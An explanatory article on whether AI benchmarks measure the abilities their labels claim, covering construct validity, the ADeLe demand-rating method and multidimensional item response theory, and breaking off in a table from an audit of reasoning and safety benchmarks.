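# What AI benchmarks measure when they are labelled as testing one ability

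## What does a benchmark's label claim, and how well are such claims supported?

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same items to several models, usually large language models of the kind behind chatbots, and compare the scores. Most benchmarks also carry a label naming the ability they supposedly test, such as reasoning, planning, mathematics or hacking. People tend to remember the label. A score of 74% means little by itself, but "74% on a test of reasoning" sounds like a fact about how well a model reasons.

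Psychologists use the term construct for an ability or trait, such as reasoning or extraversion, that they cannot observe directly and have to infer from test results. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct that its label names. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* why this matters in practice. Users and policymakers may let a system file taxes or price insurance, so they want to know whether it can do mathematics, not how it scores on one particular mathematics benchmark. Yet Kearns observes that researchers often report the score as if it were the ability.

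### A dinner and a ten-item test

Suppose someone has to cook dinner by seven o'clock with one oven. The cook needs knowledge, meaning facts, concepts and methods, such as how long a chicken takes to roast. The cook also needs planning, which means choosing a sequence of steps that would reach the goal. For example, if the cake needs a cooler oven than the chicken and can stand for an hour, it goes in first. Finally, the cook needs execution, which means carrying out those steps correctly and keeping track of the current state, such as what is in the oven and since when. People can fail at any one of these while managing the others. Knowledge, planning and execution are demands, meaning things a task requires of whoever attempts it.

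Two models take a hypothetical ten-item written test labelled "cooking ability". Six items mainly need knowledge ("At what internal temperature is chicken safe to eat?"). The other four mainly need planning. Each lists the dishes with all their times and temperatures, and the model must write a schedule that gets everything to the table at seven.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge items solved (of 6) | 6 | 2 |
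| Planning items solved (of 4) | 0 | 4 |
| Score | 60% | 60% |

A model's ability profile is its estimated level on each of several abilities. Model A, which has memorised the cookbook but cannot organise an evening, is at 100% on knowledge and 0% on planning. Model B, which can organise anything if someone supplies the facts, is at 33% on knowledge and 100% on planning. The test's demand profile is the kinds and levels of demand across its items. It is six parts knowledge to four parts planning, with almost no execution because nobody has to cook.

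A and B tie only because of that mix. If a longer version of the test has a share k of items that need knowledge, and the models keep their success rates on each kind of item, model A scores k and model B scores k/3 + (1 − k), which is 1 − 2k/3. The two scores are equal only when k is 0.6. A leads by 80% to 47% when k is 0.8, and B leads by 87% to 20% when k is 0.2. All these tests could be labelled "cooking ability", and a reader couldn't tell from the label which model would score higher.

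Most items in real benchmarks require several things at once. If a scheduling item omits the cooking times, a model needs both knowledge and planning to answer it, so we can't tell from a wrong answer which one the model lacked.

### Who attaches the label

A benchmark's creators usually label it first, often in its name. The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), for example, is a well-known set of English-language tasks. Leaderboards then add their own labels when they sort benchmarks into categories. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, sets out how the company's overall index groups nine benchmarks into four equally weighted categories: Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, lists the benchmarks in each category.

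AI companies give benchmarks their own labels when they release a model, and the companies' labels do not always agree. The table compares the labels on Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model from November 2026, with those on Google DeepMind's page for the Gemini 4 models.

| Benchmark | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | Knowledge work | Knowledge Work |
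| Terminal-Bench-Science | Agentic scientific research | Science and math | Science |
| Chartography | Visual chart recognition | Multimodal understanding | (not in the index) |

Both companies print identical scores for the model Gemini 4 Carbon on all three benchmarks. The same 53.9% on AutomationBench is therefore presented as evidence about business workflows on one page and about knowledge work on the other. The companies do use the same labels for some benchmarks, listing OSWorld under computer use and FrontierSWE under agentic coding. Where the labels differ, they often differ in breadth. For example, "visual chart recognition" nearly describes a task, while "multimodal understanding" names a broad construct that includes reading charts as a small part.

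A label can omit something that a benchmark requires. Anthropic's table lists Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields, under "Multidisciplinary reasoning", while an older Google DeepMind table, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists it under "Reasoning & knowledge". Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes a refined version of the exam as split evenly between reasoning and knowledge questions. If the original is at all similar, "reasoning" leaves out a large part of what the exam requires. A broader category is not necessarily more accurate. Google (2026) grouped the exam under "Reasoning and Academic Knowledge" with ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to a family of grid puzzles whose designer intended them to require only the most basic concepts.

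### How a label can mislead

A benchmark's label is misleading if answering the items also requires abilities besides the named one, if a model can answer them correctly without the named ability, or if the named ability has no settled definition.

Extra demands can be trivial. If a planning test accepts schedules in only one file format, a model that plans well but gets the format wrong will fail. The extra demand in GLUE is less obvious. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that its tasks mix command of English with facts about the world. Command of a language carries over from one text to the next, whereas world knowledge has no natural limit. A reader cannot tell from a single score for "language understanding" which of the two a model lacks.

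Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, is the classic case of giving right answers without having the ability being tested. He appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face, because he was reading the questioner's expressions. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a keynote lecture of December 2025. The essay also describes an experiment by Mitchell's group.

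The group used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is built around one simple concept, such as inside and outside. The models, including OpenAI's o3, received the grids as arrays of numbers that stood for colours. The researchers asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The rest of these models' rules were wrong or relied on things the designers had meant to be irrelevant, such as the numerical values of the colour codes. Counting right grids therefore overstates how well the models grasp the concepts relative to people. This inference assumes that the models used the rules they stated. In support of that assumption, the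 group found that the stated rules almost always matched the grids the models drew, including the wrong ones.

When the group gave the models images instead of numbers, the scores understated the models' reasoning in some cases. The models did badly overall, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and still drew the wrong grid because they had misjudged its dimensions. The task also tested visual perception, and failures there hid an ability the models had. A score alone can therefore overstate or understate an ability, and finding out which requires examining how the models reached their answers.

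If nobody has defined an ability, nobody can tell whether a benchmark covers it. For example, we can't judge whether ten items cover cooking until someone decides whether cooking includes shopping or rescuing a split sauce. Raji and colleagues took their paper's title from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world, with rooms such as the Carrot Room. They argued that two famous benchmarks, GLUE and ImageNet, were put together in a similar way. GLUE's makers informally surveyed colleagues for task ideas, received 30 proposals, and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and how much room models had to improve. The remaining tasks hardly test negation or the ways context changes a sentence's meaning. The makers of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, took their categories from a dictionary database that other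 researchers had built for other purposes. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States.

The labels of earlier benchmarks implied less. The shared tests of the 1980s covered speech recognition and machine translation, and they closely resembled the jobs they were labelled as testing. Raji and colleagues want the field to return to concrete, well-scoped tasks of that kind, and to study broad abilities in other ways, such as analysing errors or removing one component of a system at a time. They also hold that no dataset can measure a general ability, but their two case studies cannot support a conclusion that strong. Every test is finite, including tests for people, and a finite sample can support a general claim if the test's designers draw it sensibly from a described range of tasks. Raji and colleagues' more damaging criticism is that nobody had done this for GLUE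 or ImageNet.

### Beating people at the test

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and thereby assumed what they had to prove. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested using "G0034" instead, to see whether anyone could still be convinced that the program understood something. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) extended this criticism to the names of benchmarks. Machines had by then passed the human score on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and GLUE, and newspapers had reported that computers were becoming better readers than people.

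Three years later the journal *Nature* ran a similar headline about a Stanford report on AI progress. Mitchell responded in a 2024 essay that takes its title from the headline, *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*. The essay argues that a model can outscore people on a benchmark named after a general ability without being better than them at that ability. The model may have seen the same or very similar items in training. It may have found a shortcut, like the image classifier that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignant skin cancer. Or its score may not correlate with performance elsewhere as people's scores do. Someone who does well on a reading test usually reads contracts and novels well too, and examiners rely on that connection, but it has to be established separately for machines. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism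 of claims of general reasoning that rest on narrow tests, such as graduate-level exam questions.

This argument concerns what we can infer from a score, and it does not show that a model lacks the ability. The 2021 paper added that machines were still far from the human abilities in question, but that was a judgement about the systems of the time and is now much more dated than the argument. A defender of benchmarks could reply that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as if a single general factor lay behind the scores, so a badly labelled benchmark might still rank models in roughly the right order.

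### What 445 benchmark papers contain

Raji and Mitchell argued from chosen examples, whereas Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) surveyed the literature systematically in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out papers that did not mainly present a new benchmark and papers whose benchmarks needed audio or video, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

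For each paper a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about four things: the ability that the authors set out to measure, the task that stands in for it, the scoring, and the claims that the authors drew from the results. The main findings were these:

- 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to test. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term has many competing definitions or no clear one. Roughly four papers in ten, then, offered a definition that most researchers would accept.
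- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measures what its authors say it measures.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The last figure matters more than it may seem, because a difference between two scores can be due to chance. If the ten dinner items are a random draw from all possible ones, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so a model that scores 70% may be no better. Most real benchmarks are much larger, but the top models' scores often differ by only a point or two.

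Agreement between reviewers was below average on the questions behind the other two figures. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers. On whether a paper explicitly defines its ability, a yes-or-no question, they agreed 53.7% of the time, when two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Corrected for chance, agreement on this question was 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.31 on whether a paper assesses its benchmark's validity, and averaged 0.52 over the whole questionnaire. The 78.2% is therefore a rough estimate. The disagreement may also mean that some papers define their ability unclearly, since the reviewers were experts with the papers in front of them.

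Reviewers judged the claims consistent with the scope of the paper's own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18, and pairs of reviewers agreed on this question 93% of the time. Consistency is easier to achieve when the definition is vague. Still, much of the overreach seems to happen after publication. Raji and colleagues give an example from January 2021, when Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". In 61.2% of the papers, the ability was a composite of several parts, and where the question applied, 261 papers measured the parts separately and 46 did not. Companies that quote one number per benchmark also omit those separate results.

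The survey covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. It also predates the newest benchmarks in the 2026 release tables. It is unknown whether the makers of these omitted benchmarks do better or worse on these counts.

Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations: define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for items leaking into training data, use statistics, analyse errors, and argue explicitly for validity. Measuring only that ability is the hard part, and they suggest testing the side skills separately and adjusting the score. In the kitchen example, a tester would first ask model B for the cooking times, and count a failed schedule against its planning only if it gave the correct times. Strict answer formats, which 21.1% of the benchmarks imposed,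 can be handled the same way, by testing the format alone and allowing retries.

Bean and colleagues try the list on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems that its developers described as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". It does fairly well. The developers said what the problems involve, wrote them from scratch and reported variation over repeated runs. They also gave their model a calculator, because arithmetic slips could spoil a measurement of reasoning. However, they did no error analysis, and models later did markedly worse on fresh problems of the same kind, which suggests that the originals had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They are more reserved about reading the score as a measure of logical reasoning, because the developers themselves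 say the problems also demand reading comprehension, and the total score does not show how much of the difficulty comes from each skill. To find out, they recommend rating how much of each skill every problem demands.

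## Can the demands of each question be rated directly?

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated 16,108 benchmark items in this way, each on 18 demands, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (preprint, March 2025). They call the collection ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, and the name now also refers to the method.

The rater looks only at the question. In the dinner example, a rater would read a scheduling item and record something like "knowledge 1, planning 3" before any model had attempted it. The rating doesn't depend on which models take the test, whereas difficulty estimates based on models' answers can shift when the group of models changes.

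The items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which the researchers found largely through 2024 conference papers. They wanted benchmarks that were still hard for models at GPT-4's level and whose answers a model could check automatically, which ruled out tasks with long answers or several valid ones. They then removed items that looked wrongly marked, subjective or ambiguous, and items on which two grading models disagreed.

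### Eighteen scales

Each scale has a rubric, a guide that describes the demand and its levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (very high or beyond). Each level has three example tasks. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, quotes some of the examples for spatial reasoning. Copying a text without regard to its layout is level 0, picturing where a ball thrown in a mild wind will land is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex mechanical device is level 5. On most of the knowledge scales, the levels run from elementary school (1) to graduate study (5).

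Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities and five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two cover features that can make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet, since a model may have memorized a common item. Volume is how long a competent person would need to complete the item, on a logarithmic scale. Zhou and colleagues also record the chance that a guess would be wrong (75% for a multiple-choice question with four options), but they don't count it as a demand.

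They wanted level 4 in spatial reasoning to be as demanding as level 4 in chemistry. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l, so nearly everyone can solve level 1 and one person in a thousand can solve level 4. They started from education statistics for the knowledge scales and extended the rule to the other scales by judgement. Romero and colleagues have since tried to tie the levels to real people's success rates. *Tracking AI progress*, which uses some of their data, considers the extrapolation to the world's population too fragile to rely on for now.

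GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rates each item. Each prompt contains one rubric, one item and an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. It doesn't include the correct answer. Each item's demand profile takes eighteen prompts, and the whole collection took 289,944 ratings.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Nature* a year later under the same title. The long supplement includes the full ratings of three items, which are about a population, a Baron Todd and a 58-year-old man.

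| Scale | Population | Baron Todd | 58-year-old man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scanning | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Verbal expression | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning and abstraction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Critical thinking | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Knowing what one knows | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Modelling other minds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
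| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge: applied sciences | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Knowledge: everyday | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge: formal sciences | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Knowledge: natural sciences | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Knowledge: social sciences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Volume | 1 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4o rated the item about the 58-year-old man at level 5 on the applied-sciences rubric, which covers medicine, law and engineering. Level 5 means graduate training. It rated natural-science knowledge at level 4, about undergraduate level. The item also requires a moderate amount of logic and some calculation, but the calculation is only at level 2. A model that gets the item wrong most likely lacked the specialist knowledge, so the item would be badly misplaced under a label such as "quantitative reasoning".

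ADeLe has five scales for knowledge but none specifically for planning or execution. Its logical-reasoning rubric covers both making decisions and applying procedures, so choosing a sequence of steps and carrying it out are largely rated on the same scale. In the dinner test, ADeLe's ratings could separate the cookbook questions from the scheduling questions, but they would have trouble separating a cook who plans badly from one who plans well and then loses track of the oven.

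### Do people give the same ratings?

Five of the 2025 paper's co-authors rated 900 items, 50 for each scale. Three of them rated every item independently. When their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed; otherwise they took the majority rating. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected if raters chose at random. The index is 1 for identical ratings, and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.75 for applied sciences.

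An average of 0.86 is compatible with GPT-4o being one level off much of the time, because by the usual formula, two raters who differed by exactly one level on every item of a six-level scale would still get 0.83. Ratings this accurate are good enough to describe a benchmark of several hundred items, provided the errors are not all in one direction, but the profile of any one item is approximate. The raters had also helped to produce the method, so their agreement shows only that people who know the rubrics well can apply them consistently. People new to the rubrics might do worse.

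Some rating errors tend to go in one direction. Zhou and colleagues found several items that people rated well below GPT-4o's rating, but none that people rated two or more levels above it. One of these items was about the results of fertilisation. People rated it 0 for applied sciences, presumably because they regarded it as natural science, and GPT-4o rated it 4.

It would be worrying if GPT-4o misjudged mainly the items it could not solve. In the supplement, the correlation between its disagreements with people and its own wrong answers is close to zero on average over the 18 scales, at −0.06. But that average cancels out positive and negative values, such as 0.38 for applied sciences and −0.35 for attention. With 50 items per scale, it is hard to tell which of these are noise.

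The choice of rater matters less. DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, agreed with the people almost as well (0.83), and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B agreed somewhat less (0.74). Shuffling the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions hardly changed GPT-4o's ratings.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Once the items have ratings, researchers can check a benchmark's label in two ways. A benchmark is sensitive if its items cover a range of levels of the named demand. A planning test with only three-dish dinners is not sensitive, because it cannot distinguish a good planner from an excellent one. A benchmark is specific if its items require little of any other ability.

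Many of the 20 benchmarks failed at least one test. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, all labelled as testing reasoning about time, had items within a narrow range of levels, so Zhou and colleagues judged them insensitive. The Civil Service Examination, labelled "logical reasoning", failed on specificity because its items also required considerable ability on every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The Reasoning part of LiveBench, meant to test only logical and spatial reasoning, had a similar problem.

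The researchers, signing as the ADeLe Team, went further in a 2026 note, *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*. For each of 14 benchmarks, it lists the demands the makers claimed to measure and the demands the items did measure. It also gives the percentage of all the listed demands that appear on both lists. SciBench, a set of university science problems, had the highest share at 40%, followed by the olympiad collection Omni-Math at 33%. Nine benchmarks got 0%, and the table shows the clearest of these.

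| Benchmark | Named ability | Measured instead |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| LiveBench Reasoning | Logical and spatial reasoning | Abstraction; identifying relevant information |
| MenatQA, TempReason, TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge |
| SAT | Critical thinking and problem-solving | Atypicality |

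A benchmark can require logic in every item and still get a zero for sensitivity if the levels are bunched together, so the Civil Service Examination's zero doesn't mean that it requires no logic. The zeros also depend on how the team translated labels into scales. ADeLe has no scale for reasoning about time, so the team had to count TimeQA's claim as one about quantitative and logical reasoning. Someone who thinks that ordering events in time is a separate skill could reasonably fault the rubrics rather than TimeQA. In addition, LiveBench Reasoning contributed only 56 items.

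A benchmark's specificity also depends on which models are tested. Nearly every written question requires some reading, but this does no harm if all the models read well. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system fails because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. The third demand doesn't affect the result, because the system has more than enough of that ability. A side demand therefore makes a benchmark less specific only when it is near or above the level of the models tested, and a benchmark that was unspecific for the models of 2023 may be much more specific for later ones.

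The supplement to the *Nature* version applies the same analysis to 12 benchmarks labelled "reasoning", including the easy and hard sets of olympiad problems in OlymMATH. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.8% on the easy set and 13.3% on the hard set. The ratings support the explanation that the hard set requires more reasoning. Reasoning demands are mostly around level 3 in the easy set and mostly at level 4 in the hard set, while the side demands rise only slightly.

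RIMO also has two versions. One uses olympiad problems with numerical answers, and the other requires proofs, which a grader stops marking at the first flawed step. Models do worse on the proofs, and the RIMO paper attributes the whole drop to weaker mathematical reasoning. According to the ratings, though, the two versions require similar levels of reasoning. The proofs require much more verbal expression, as well as more comprehension and more monitoring of one's own thinking. The stricter marking probably contributes to the drop too.

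### From ratings to an ability

A tester can also use the ratings to estimate how able a model is, by running it on all the items and plotting its success rate against the level of one demand. However, the model may fail an item with a low chemistry demand because another of the item's demands is high. To limit this, Zhou and colleagues keep an item at level l only if none of its other demands is above l. All three items in the table have level 2 for identifying relevant information, but only the population item counts towards the curve for that demand, because the other two each have a demand above 2.

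They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the points:

P(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(l − a)))

Here P(l) is the chance of success at level l, k is how steeply that chance falls as the level rises, and a is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. This level is approximately the model's ability. The exact definition of ability is the area under the curve from level 0, which equals (1/k) ln(1 + e^(ka)). It is almost the same as a unless the model is very weak, and it can't be negative.

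Zhou and colleagues illustrate the procedure with Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, and the scale for natural-science knowledge. The filter left 3,785 of the 16,108 items, all at level 2 or above. Success fell as the level rose, and the fitted curve crossed 50% at 4.3. A model with an ability of 4.3 can still fail items at level 4 and below. If k were 1, for example, it would succeed on about 79% of items at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5.

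The model's plain score on those 3,785 items was 62%. Zhou and colleagues point out that a tester could lower this to below 40% by repeating the 699 items at level 5 many times. The ability would stay at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change. This stability is the main advantage over a plain score, which changes with the mix of items, as the scores of models A and B did in the cooking test.

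The estimates have less evidence behind them at the top of the scale. No item is rated above 5, because level 5 includes everything harder. The fit also includes an artificial point, a success rate of zero at an imaginary level 20. Depending on how one reads the description, this point carries half as much weight as everything else combined, or more. It makes little difference for Llama-3.1-405B, whose success rate has already dropped by level 5. But if a model still solves most items at level 5, the data don't show where its success rate drops, so the artificial point largely determines where the fit places the drop. *Tracking AI progress* covers 21 models and finds that the best of them are now beyond level 5 on every scale. For such models, the method can show that an ability is high, but not how high.

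### When the rating and the solver disagree

A rubric describes what a competent solver would need, but a particular model may reach the answer in a way that can't be seen by reading the question. Models that Mitchell's group tested on ConceptARC sometimes produced the right grid from an unintended rule, and the puzzle's rating would be the same whichever rule they used. Atypicality is meant to account for answers that a model has memorized, but GPT-4o can only estimate how common an item is.

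Models fail more often as the rated levels rise, which is the best evidence that the ratings reflect something real. For each demand, Zhou and colleagues looked only at the items where it was the highest or tied for highest. Success fell as the level rose on every scale except spatial reasoning, 17 of the 18, though the relation was weak for everyday knowledge, social-science knowledge and modelling other minds.

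The researchers explain the weak results by a shortage of suitable items. That is plausible for modelling other minds, where the filter leaves only 343 items, but less convincing for everyday knowledge, where it leaves more than 4,800, going by the counts in the ADeLe Team's note. Perhaps models have read so much that little-known facts are not much harder for them than well-known ones. If so, a scale based on what people find hard would be a poor guide to what models find hard, at least for everyday knowledge.

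The 18 ratings carry information that a single rating of overall difficulty does not. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each item's overall difficulty from 1 to 5, and compared how well that rating and the full set of 18 separated the items a model solved from those it failed. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the single rating scored 0.73 and the full set scored 0.84. The 18 ratings also help predict results on unfamiliar tasks.

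Questions that can be solved in more than one way are harder to rate. *Tracking AI progress* describes a hypothetical question that requires reading several documents, extracting distances and angles between small villages, and calculating how far apart two of them are. A rater would give it high levels for attention and quantitative reasoning, but a model that can recall the distance needs neither. Psychologists call abilities compensatory when one can make up for the lack of another. A profile with one number per demand cannot show that either of two abilities would be enough.

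A real item about a celebrity who is the subject of gossip suggests that this is not rare. If she stays silent, the public will believe the rumours, and if she denies them, they will spread further. The solver must choose which of four statements has to be true. Both the human raters and GPT-4o gave this item the maximum of 5 for modelling other minds, and GPT-4o answered it correctly. But the item already states what the public will do in each case, so a solver can work out by elementary logic that she can't stop the damage, because both options end badly.

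The scales also overlap. Across the collection, abstraction correlates closely with logical reasoning and with the scales for monitoring one's own thinking, and two of the correlations are above 0.8. Zhou and colleagues reply that two demands are distinct as long as someone could write an item that is high in one and low in the other. That is a fair definition of distinct concepts, but it doesn't help much with measurement if the benchmarks contain few such items, because the curves for the two demands are then drawn from many of the same successes and failures.

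Overlap affects the ability estimates as well. *Tracking AI progress* gives the example of an item at level 4 for formal sciences and 3 for natural sciences, and a model with abilities of 6 and 1. The model will probably fail because its natural-science ability is too low. The filter nevertheless counts the failure against the model's formal-science ability and leaves the item out of the natural-science curve. Similarly, an item at level 5 for logic and 2 for everything else counts the same on the logic curve as an item at level 5 for everything, although the second is surely harder. This distorts the estimates most for models with uneven abilities, for which a profile would be most useful.

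### Tasks with many steps

All these ratings apply to single questions. A long task can be hard even if every step is easy, because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, completes 50 steps without an error only 36% of the time. Zhou and colleagues use the term "amalgamation" for making a benchmark harder by packing many simple things into one item. They introduced the volume scale to separate this from real increases in the reasoning required. Level 5 on that scale means at least 16 hours of work for a competent person.

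The profile includes the volume of work but not how often each demand comes up. Suppose one project requires a single difficult plan followed by 200 routine steps, and another requires a new difficult plan every hour. Both could get the same level for reasoning and the same level for volume, but a model that can make one good plan might complete the first and fail the second. The rater also sees only the starting instructions, while an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with tools, creates some of the difficulties itself. If it deletes the wrong file at step 10, the task then also requires recovering that file.

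The evidence so far isn't enough to show how much this matters. The 2025 items are text questions with short answers, and the models answered them without tools. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of the items involve interaction or adapting to events. The ADeLe Team's note shows only 48 items at level 5 on the volume curve.

Researchers have started to use the rubrics for other purposes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies them in a study of models' propensities, meaning what models tend to do rather than what they can do. In May 2026 the project page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, still presented the first version of the collection. The ADeLe Team names the arrival of much stronger models and agents since March 2025 as a limitation of that version, and invites other researchers to help define new versions. To address the ceiling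 at level 5, the 2025 paper had already proposed a second rubric that would spread only the items at level 5 over levels 5 to 10, leaving the old ratings intact.

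## What do the right and wrong answers of many models reveal?

A rater using ADeLe reads a question without looking at which models solved it. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from psychology, instead uses only a table of results, with a row for each solver, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. Researchers use the pattern of ones and zeros to estimate how difficult each item is, how able each solver is, and how many separate abilities they have to assume to explain it.

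Suppose five models take four items from the cooking test.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every model that solves item 2 also solves item 1, so item 1 looks like an easier test of the same thing. Items 3 and 4 are related in the same way. But model A solves item 2 and fails item 4, while model B does the reverse. If only one ability mattered, then, luck aside, the stronger model should solve everything the other solves. Two abilities would easily explain the pattern if items 1 and 2 depend on one and items 3 and 4 on the other. We can see this from the table without reading the items, but the table alone doesn't show that the first ability is knowledge of cooking. Five models are far too few to rule out luck.

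### The formulas

The most common version with one ability is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates models with ability below b from those with ability above b. (In the ADeLe formula, a stood for ability.) The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 1 higher, its chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3.

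A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed table most probable. The average ability is usually set to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so θ = 1 means one standard deviation above the average of the models tested. Unlike ADeLe's levels, θ has no meaning apart from that group. *Fluid Benchmarking*, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applied a one-ability version of this method to six well-known benchmarks.

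Many tests need more than one ability. Briggs, in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, gives the example of a reading test that draws on vocabulary, sentence processing and comprehension of whole passages, and warns that forcing one ability onto such data can distort the estimates for both items and people. The version with several abilities is

P(correct) = σ(a·θ − b)

Now θ is a list of the model's abilities, and a is a list of the item's discriminations, one for each ability. The dot means that we multiply each ability by its discrimination and add the results, so with two abilities a·θ is a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂. The single number b makes the item harder or easier for every model. (It corresponds to the product of a and b in the one-ability formula.)

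An item with a = (1.5, 0.2) and b = 0 depends mostly on the first ability. For a model with θ = (1, −1), a·θ is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and the chance of success is σ(1.3), or 0.79. For a model with θ = (−1, 1), a·θ is −1.3 and the chance is 0.21. On an item with a = (0.2, 1.5) and the same b, the two models' chances would be reversed.

The formula adds the abilities up, so it treats them as compensatory, meaning that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. On an item with a = (1, 1) and b = 0, a model with θ = (1, 1) and a model with θ = (4, −2) both have an 88% chance of answering correctly. That would be wrong for a scheduling item that omits the cooking times, because a cook can't work out how long a chicken takes by planning well. An alternative is to calculate a separate chance for each ability and multiply them, which would give the balanced model a 53% chance and the lopsided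 one 12%. An additive formula can therefore misdescribe items that need knowledge and planning together, even when it is well fitted.

### An audit of 16 benchmarks

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) uses the approach with several abilities to check labels. Ai2 analysed the answers of 100 open-weight models, which anyone can download, to more than 34,000 items from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks are normally used to measure general reasoning, and the other ten come from the suite that Ai2 uses to test the safety of its Olmo 3 models.

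Ai2 didn't give the program any information about which ability each benchmark was supposed to measure. The analysis still produced two dominant dimensions, one matching the reasoning benchmarks and the other matching most of the safety benchmarks. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. Ai2 then correlated the models' scores on each benchmark with their estimated positions on the two dimensions.

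| Benchmark | Used to measure | Correlation with "general reasoning" | Correlation with "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | General reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| MuSR | General reasoning | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| StrongReject | Safety | −0.16 | −0.84 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
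| ToxiGen | Safety | 0.40 | −0.32 |
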